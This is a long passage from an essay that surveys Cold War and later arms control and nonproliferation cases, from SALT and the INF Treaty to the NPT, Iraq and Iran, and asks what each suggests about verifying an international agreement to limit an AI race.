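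Daley wants similar joint tests for AI. However, better science has not brought a complete nuclear test ban into force. A treaty opened for signature in 1996, with a global monitoring network to support it, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

Political scientist Nancy Gallagher's work helps explain why technical progress may not be enough. Coe and Vaynman count her among the scholars who see domestic politics as the most serious obstacle to arms control. Measurement alone can't settle how much verification is adequate, so the answer depends partly on who has the power to decide. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president may accept a small risk of undetected nuclear tests, but the treaty must also satisfy senators who are much more suspicious. When seismologists learned to identify smaller explosions, opponents could point to even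 smaller ones, or to explosions that a cheater had muffled in an underground cavity.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics obstructs agreements so much only because monitoring usually exposes secrets. If inspections were harmless, a government could accept enough of them to satisfy its rival's hawks. Their argument seems too optimistic about hawks who oppose the agreement for other reasons and cite verification as a respectable objection. But it explains why the same Senate can accept one treaty and reject another.

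### Reconnaissance satellites and the 1972 agreements

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the country when a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful mission of the secret Corona satellite programme photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American analysts thought the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than in earlier forecasts.

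American officers used satellite photographs to locate targets, and analysts used the same photographs to count what the Soviet Union had built. The Soviet Union soon had reconnaissance satellites of its own and stopped objecting to American ones as illegal espionage.

Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. Talks in 1964 on freezing strategic forces failed. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and succeeded in 1972. They attribute the difference mainly to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to check the limits without inspectors.

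The change from no missile freeze in 1964 to a freeze in 1972 is the best evidence for the shared-capabilities argument, because the countries and weapons were the same and the ability to monitor them had improved. But the balance of missiles had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders might have refused a freeze that kept them far behind, even with perfect satellite monitoring. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States.

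The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. An interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and also capped submarine launchers. Under both agreements, each country would check the other's compliance by national technical means, which are satellites and other forms of remote collection. Each promised not to interfere with the other's collection or hinder it by deliberately concealing weapons.

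The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the satellites the other used to choose targets, because each relied on its own satellites in the same way. Satellites are the clearest Cold War example of a capability that helped states both prepare for war and verify an agreement.

The clause also proved useful when the Soviet Union cheated. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The United States had evidence of the violation and could withhold a treaty the Soviet Union wanted. Even so, getting the Soviet Union to admit the violation took six years,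 which would be far too slow for a breakout in AI.

The interim agreement limited only launchers, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. This left a serious gap, and both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets. An American Minuteman III carried three, and a Poseidon submarine missile about ten. The number of warheads climbed while launchers stayed within the limit. A treaty that counted data centres could go wrong in the same way if developers got much more capable models from the same chips.

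Some historians give verification less weight in explaining the 1972 agreements. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world. Both accounts help explain why the governments wanted agreements. They are compatible with the claim that satellites made the agreements possible, but they make it harder to say how much satellites contributed.

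### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

American intelligence was also good at finding weapons that the Soviet Union relied on hiding. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, argues that the United States became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed. The methods Ross (2015) lists in *Article Review 41* include microphones on the sea floor and in long cables towed behind ships, which listened for submarines, and satellites and other systems that intercepted radio signals.

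The United States used this knowledge to compete. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a 1980s American strategy that explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a global war. The Soviet Union learned a great deal about American naval operations from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. The Soviets built quieter submarines and kept many of their missile submarines in defended waters near home.

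Submarine tracking is a difficult case for the shared-capabilities argument. To sink a submarine, an attacker must know its current location. Verifying a treaty limit on submarines requires only a count, which satellites can provide by watching shipyards and ports. The ability to follow submarines at sea did little for verification, but it brought the United States closer to being able to disarm the Soviet Union and gave the Soviets a reason to arm.

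Long and Green's evidence also weakens Fearon's case that a disarming strike is very unlikely to work, since some of the hardest targets may have been easier to find than he supposes, though how much easier is uncertain. Ross admires their research but notes that critics will object to its frequent use of "could have" or "likely". Long and Green themselves warn against reading stronger claims into their work. Tracking many submarines also falls far short of destroying every weapon that could reach an American city.

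Ross thinks the ability to find such weapons makes a first strike more tempting in a crisis and pushes major powers to build more weapons. Interviews with former Soviet officials support the second point. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that nearly all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. They had felt insecure even when the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union kept building the heavy land-based missiles that Washington considered destabilising, partly because they cost less and Soviet geography made submarines difficult to deploy.

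American officials were just as suspicious. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the influence of "Team B", a panel that reassessed intelligence on Soviet forces in 1976. American estimates came to portray the Soviet Union as rejecting stable deterrence and aiming to fight and win a nuclear war, although Moscow denied seeking military advantage. By then the United States could count Soviet silos very accurately by satellite. Each government could see the other's missiles and still misjudge their purpose.

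The United States and the Soviet Union signed major arms control agreements in 1972, 1987 and 1991, even as the United States was tracking Soviet submarines. Its intelligence advantage fed the arms race but did not rule out limits on it. The argument that the capabilities needed to win a race also make cooperation feasible therefore holds better for intelligence used to count weapons than for intelligence used to destroy them. In the case of AI, knowing where a data centre is could help a rival verify an agreement or attack the site, but a map of the weak points in its cooling and power supply would mainly help a saboteur.

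### The Biological Weapons Convention

In April 1972, six weeks before the missile agreements, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could consult the others or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Satellites could do little to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, and a small sealed vial can hold enough of a culture to start production again. The United States signed the convention partly because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the country had a large nuclear arsenal and saw little need for them.

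The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it to everyone's satisfaction or do much about it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. The American and British governments pressed Moscow about it, mostly in private, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

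The United States and the Soviet Union signed both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention in the spring of 1972, which makes the two useful to compare. The missile treaty had verification and some enforcement behind it, while the biological convention had almost none. Satellites found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the missile treaty, while workers were still building it. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for some 16 years before a defector gave Western governments a detailed account.

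Distrust did damage on both sides. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. If they thought the United States was cheating too, inspections might have reassured them as well as exposing their own cheating. Or they might have kept cheating anyway, since biological weapons could have been useful to the Soviet armed forces whatever the Americans did.

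States later tried to add inspections, but the transparency-security trade-off was severe. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol because it thought the proposed visits would fail to catch cheating while exposing biodefence work and trade secrets.

Of the Cold War cases, secret AI research probably has most in common with biological weapons research. Both can be done by a few people in ordinary-looking buildings, and both produce something easy to copy. Large training runs are easier to detect, so an AI treaty would be more like the missile agreements as long as dangerous models needed huge data centres, and more like the Biological Weapons Convention if smaller facilities became enough.

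### Inspections under the INF Treaty and START

The missiles that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned were small and could be moved at night on mobile launchers, so satellites could miss them. Verifying the ban therefore required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

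After talks resumed in 1985, the Americans narrowed the proposal to having inspectors watch the exits of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory also made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American engineers designed a sensor that could identify the banned type without revealing how the permitted one worked. Cankaya's proposed sealed facility for AI has the same purpose.

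Soviet policy changed mainly because Mikhail Gorbachev's government reassessed the danger of inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and records of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, which show that Soviet leaders came to believe the armed forces were hiding waste and incompetence more than vital secrets. In their view, inspections would embarrass the generals but hardly alter the balance of power.

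In her book, Vaynman also argues that political upheaval inside a rival can make an agreement more likely by creating uncertainty about its intentions. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat has little reason to negotiate. If new leaders in the rival state bring that estimate nearer to 50%, it may take a chance, provided that inspections are strict. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity meant for American policy. On this account, the two governments thought the INF Treaty was worth attempting because they were unsure of each other's intentions, and they needed intrusive inspections because they did not trust each other.

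The INF Treaty let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the factories and made visits to confirm the destruction of missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. According to Washington, Russia began the cruise missile tests in 2008 that led the United States to withdraw in 2019. American intelligence detected the alleged violation without inspectors, but detection did not save the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kinds of missile.

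In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which capped each side at 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules and provided for many kinds of inspection. The Soviet Union broke up five months later. The breakup was the closest either side came to winning the Cold War, and the United States still wanted verification. It kept the treaty, sent inspectors and paid for equipment to dismantle former Soviet weapons. Russia accepted the help while its economy was collapsing.

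Stockpiles then fell sharply. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of treaties between the two countries. The treaties made the cuts easier to check and harder to reverse, but the end of the rivalry also gave both governments a reason to make them. Nobody can say how far the arsenals would have fallen without the treaties, or if the rivalry had continued.

### New START after the inspectors left

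The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total, including those in storage. The limit on the total was meant to keep either country from quickly exceeding the deployed limits by bringing launchers out of storage. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, which the host could cover to hide their design. The two countries made 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed.

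In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, blaming Western military support for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia then stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Relying on national technical means alone, American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

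In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time since 1972.

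Both countries can now deploy warheads that they have in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many and how soon.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, with some silos taking several years to reload | About 400 more |
| Submarines | A realistic 400–500 more, over many months | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

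At most, each deployed arsenal could nearly double, though the federation considers this highly unlikely. Opinions differ on the immediate danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes both countries as poised to deploy more weapons, while RUSI's *New START Expiry* argues that neither can begin a major build-up. The answer depends largely on whether a build-up means loading existing warheads or making new missiles, which takes far longer.

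Diplomacy has moved slowly. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal for the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, 2026). In August, Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

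The United States and Russia could still monitor each other when New START expired in February 2026. Their satellites still work, and the federation points to a proposal for using national and commercial satellites to count missile launchers and bombers without inspectors. Each country can also still answer a build-up with one of its own. They lacked the will to keep a limit that both had mostly observed for 15 years. Capabilities may make an agreement feasible, but New START shows that they aren't enough to sustain it.

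Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, draws the stronger conclusion that meaningful arms control agreements are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the present order while its rivals want to overturn it. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, finds that a century of agreements repeatedly left the United States worse off. Trachtenberg's reason fits the quarrel over Ukraine well but the INF Treaty badly, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes the narrower and more easily accepted point that adversaries have to be willing to negotiate before anyone can work out how to enforce an agreement.

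China's growing arsenal has added another difficulty. In Geneva in February, a senior American official called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. They announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, and it signed one only after it caught up.

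## Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as a test

For much of the Cold War, neither superpower could dominate the other, but the winner of an AI race would be far stronger than its rivals and would have to keep them below some level of capability. Since the 1940s, the United States has tried to keep other countries, often much weaker ones, from getting nuclear weapons. These cases show how containment works when one side has most of the power.

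Nuclear weapons should also be easier to contain than AI, because a state that wants a bomb usually needs large plants and several years to make the uranium or plutonium. If a dominant state struggles to contain a nuclear programme, it will probably find a secret AI project even harder to contain.

### A treaty that two rivals enforced together

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is one reason the number is so low. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. *The Nuclear Club* describes a bargain in which these five kept their status in return for working to reduce and eventually eliminate their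 arsenals, while the other members gave up nuclear weapons but kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

Some scholars call the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty a grand bargain among countries that would mostly rather go without the bomb than see it spread. Others call it a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty needed both willing compliance and superpower coercion to work. If the superpowers were willing to commit only enough resources to coerce six determined states, for example, most countries would have to comply willingly. Those countries would be more willing if they expected the superpowers to stop the few that would otherwise cheat.

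The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States had punished an ally for seeking the bomb while the Soviet Union did nothing, the ally might have turned to Moscow. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, American intelligence confirmed the find, and both governments pressed South Africa, which did not carry out the test. It later built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them around 1990.

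Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began to collude after France and China got nuclear weapons and became more difficult allies. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that their explanation leaves out the wider Cold War. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that Washington changed its policy because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. He argues that the two governments cooperated because each had become vulnerable to the other.

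They were also selective. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help. The same forum quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the issue aside for now.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is good evidence that rivals can share intelligence and jointly pressure third countries. If the United States and China agreed on a limit for AI, they could probably impose it on most of the world. But the NPT did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to stop building their own weapons, while an agreement to limit the AI race would have to restrict the rivals' own AI development.

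### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that NPT members are not using civilian nuclear material for weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and they have four main steps:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the state's records with what they find by counting, weighing and taking samples.
3. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.
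4. If the figures don't match or the state refuses access, the agency's 35-nation board can declare it in breach and report it to the United Nations Security Council.

Inspectors aim to notice that a bomb's worth of material is missing before anyone could turn it into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the agency uses a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Because a state could make this uranium into a weapon quickly, inspectors should normally check it every month.

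This accounting works well for material that the inspectors know about. Before 1991, however, Iraq secretly enriched uranium while inspectors visited its declared sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold". In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

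The agency also cannot enforce compliance. That is up to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. Those five do not have to accept full inspections themselves. An agreement between the United States and China on AI could not copy this exemption, because each would insist on inspecting the other.

The table gives the main facts of five attempts to stop a country from getting the bomb.

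| | What outsiders knew | Their leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1970s–1988 | A lot, from inspectors and a spy | Protection, arms and reactor fuel | Programme ended |
| Iraq, 1981–2003 | They missed the programme, then missed its end | Sanctions, bombing and invasion | Disarmed, then invaded |
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Inspectors caught a false declaration | Aid, but force was too costly | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
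| Libya, 2003–2011 | Spies had penetrated its supplier | Sanctions relief and fear of attack | Disarmed, and its ruler later overthrown |
| Iran, 2015–2026 | A lot until 2021, and very little now | Sanctions and air strikes | Known enrichment plants wrecked, uranium missing |

### Taiwan

Taiwan began working towards a nuclear weapon after China tested one in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making plutonium, and the reactor started up in 1973. By 1976 American officials and IAEA inspectors had found signs that Taiwan was preparing to separate plutonium from used fuel. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised to stop.

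The work resumed in the 1980s. The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing, which gave Taiwan more reason to want its own nuclear weapon. The CIA had recruited Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute that did the research. In January 1988 he left for the United States with evidence that the programme was still going. Washington demanded that Taiwan close the reactor, and Taiwan did so that year.

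Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for weapons, power station fuel and any hope of help against China. *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies proliferation, reports his finding that countries more dependent on the United States were more likely to hold off on building the bomb. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up after they had started.

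It may also have helped that Taiwan never had to confess to seeking the bomb. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that governments caught seeking the bomb are more likely to comply if they can deny that they ever cheated. Nuclear technology has civilian uses, so a government can close a suspicious facility and say it was only for research. AI has even more civilian uses, which makes cheating harder to prove but could make it easier for a government to back down.

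The United States had good intelligence, access for inspectors and strong leverage, and Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme ended without military force, as one would expect if the shared-capabilities argument were right. But most of that leverage came from US protection of Taiwan, and Washington has no such leverage over China. Even under this pressure, Taiwan broke its first promise, and proving it required a spy inside the programme.

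### Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor complex in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, reports that Saddam then decided to put more resources into the nuclear programme and that his scientists drew up concrete plans for a weapon. He told them to avoid sensitive purchases abroad that might alert intelligence agencies. This ruled out plutonium and large centrifuge plants, but it also hid the work. Israeli intelligence did not begin to hear about the secret enrichment programme until 1989.

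Iraq then invaded Kuwait in August 1990. American bombing during the Gulf War destroyed much of the programme. Two scholars cited in the chapter think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded.

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It sent inspectors and said heavy sanctions would stay until they were satisfied. Saddam soon had most of the undeclared weapons destroyed in secret, together with the records. He hoped the inspectors would find nothing and leave, but the inspectors stayed, and Iraq could no longer prove that the weapons were gone.

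For four years Iraq admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew. Then Hussein Kamil defected in August 1995. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the weapons programmes, and after he left, Iraq handed over boxes of documents. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes, but at the time Western officials took the documents as proof of how well Iraq could hide things.

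A hypothetical example shows why further inspections did little to reassure them. Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has banned weapons and thinks Iraq could hide them from an inspection 80% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the official should still be 88% sure. An inspection that finds nothing can reassure only someone who believes it would probably have found the weapons.

Iraqi leaders also stopped expecting a reward for complying. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to overthrow Saddam. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

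UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

Coe and Vaynman blame the transparency-security trade-off for Iraq's obstruction of inspections. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he lived there too. The security office that hid weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on the lack of assurance, because before 1998 Saddam's circle was still discussing how to get the sanctions lifted. The two explanations are compatible, since Saddam would have had less to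 fear from inspectors in his palaces if he had believed that compliance would keep him in power.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva adds that Saddam took credible steps to reopen talks just before the invasion and the Bush administration ignored them. If so, better information would not have been enough to prevent the war.

The United States had already defeated Iraq, was patrolling much of its airspace and had severely damaged its economy, but it didn't know that Iraq had disarmed as it wanted. The winner of an AI race could face the same problem with a rival that had secretly deleted its models.

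### North Korea

In 1992, North Korea let inspectors in and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also revealed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. When the IAEA asked to see them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT.

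The inspectors had caught a secretive government lying about a few grams of metal, but it was hard to do anything about it. In May 1994, American commanders told President Clinton that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months. North Korean artillery could also hit Seoul. North Korea therefore had a strong deterrent before it had tested a nuclear weapon.

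The two governments reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and an international project to build two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. Inspectors would have to wait years to see the waste sites.

The freeze lasted eight years. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the two larger reactors, if finished, would have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 30 bombs. They were never completed. But the power reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea began secretly seeking enriched uranium as another way to build a bomb. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the fuel oil stopped and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT in January 2003,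 extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods stored under the freeze, and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) write in *From Crisis to Opportunity* that the North Korean threat remained significant after nearly three decades of sanctions. They say earlier policies had limited success when these included economic and political incentives.

The case of North Korea supports the pessimistic half of the shared-capabilities argument. The United States had no response it was willing to use, so it could neither make North Korea stop nor enforce an agreement permanently. China would be even harder to coerce, since it already has nuclear weapons and a much larger economy. But a weakly enforced deal did delay North Korea's nuclear program for several years, and a similar delay might be worth a lot in an AI race that could be over in two years.

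### Libya

Libya had joined the NPT in 1975, but from the late 1990s it bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. British and American intelligence agencies had penetrated the network. In October 2003, while Libya was already in secret talks with both governments, the agencies arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli. On 19 December, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American, British and international experts removed or secured the nuclear equipment within months.

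Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq, which began in March, the same month as the talks. Others pointed out that Libyan officials had offered in 1999 to discuss banned weapons because they wanted to escape sanctions. The evidence fits a combination of the two. Libya had wanted a deal for years, and the invasion and the intercepted ship gave it more reason to settle.

Libya also received the promised benefits fairly quickly. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions are more likely to work if relief is prompt and meaningful, and that governments sometimes have to put the nuclear issue ahead of their other disputes. The United States did this with Libya but refused to with Iraq.

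In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French aircraft began bombing his army. That month North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

The intervention had nothing to do with the nuclear agreement, and in 2003 Libya was still years away from a bomb, with much of its equipment in crates. Gaddafi might have fallen even if he had kept the program. But a leader deciding whether to disarm will notice that Gaddafi gave up his program and was later overthrown. Western governments could offer Gaddafi trade and diplomatic recognition, but they could not bind their successors to leave him alone eight years later. The winner of an AI race would need its promises to hold for much longer.

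### Iran: a year's warning

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened it from two to three months to about a year.

Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, when there is much more unwanted material to remove. The table shows estimates of how long 5,060 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges, the number the deal allowed it to run, would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The estimates assume that each machine does 0.9 units of separation work a year, that Iran has plenty of the starting material and that rearranging the machines takes no time.

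| Starting material | Share of the work left | Time for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 100% | 14 months |
| Enriched to 5% | 20% | 3 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 5% | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 1% | 5 days |

The deal therefore limited the uranium as well as the machines. Iran could enrich only to 3.67% and keep only 300 kilograms of the gas that it fed into its centrifuges. That gas held about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs. Inspectors watched every stage from the mines to the centrifuge workshops, and Iran could delay them at a suspicious site for at most 24 days. That delay was tolerable with a year's warning, but it would be far too long for an AI agreement.

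Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, the withdrawal showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon the other party's commitments. Bell et al. (2023) argue that American success against proliferation rests on both material power and domestic agreement, because domestic agreement makes American promises credible for longer.

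Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the withdrawal and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut off inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. Two months later it began enriching to 60%. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found in November 2024 that Iran's ability to produce weapons-grade uranium had grown again since August.

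The agreement had worked while both sides kept to it, but the stronger side left first. The United States had ample means to detect and punish Iranian cheating, while Iran had few ways to punish an American withdrawal.

### Whether force destroyed verification in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined on 22 June and struck three nuclear sites.

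The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left the plants with no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

They also cut off most of what inspectors could see. The agency's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The agency now says it cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

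The stockpile is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Because 99% of the enrichment work is done, a hidden plant with fewer than 200 advanced centrifuges, each five times as productive as the first-generation machines, could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in a month. Iran would also need to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon around it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible site for rebuilding the programme.

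Monitoring began to recover after the first war. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared sites. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information on the country's uranium. But it did let inspectors into undamaged facilities, according to WDEF's February 2026 article *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*.

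On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. Since then inspectors have visited only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently from 12 to 15 September.

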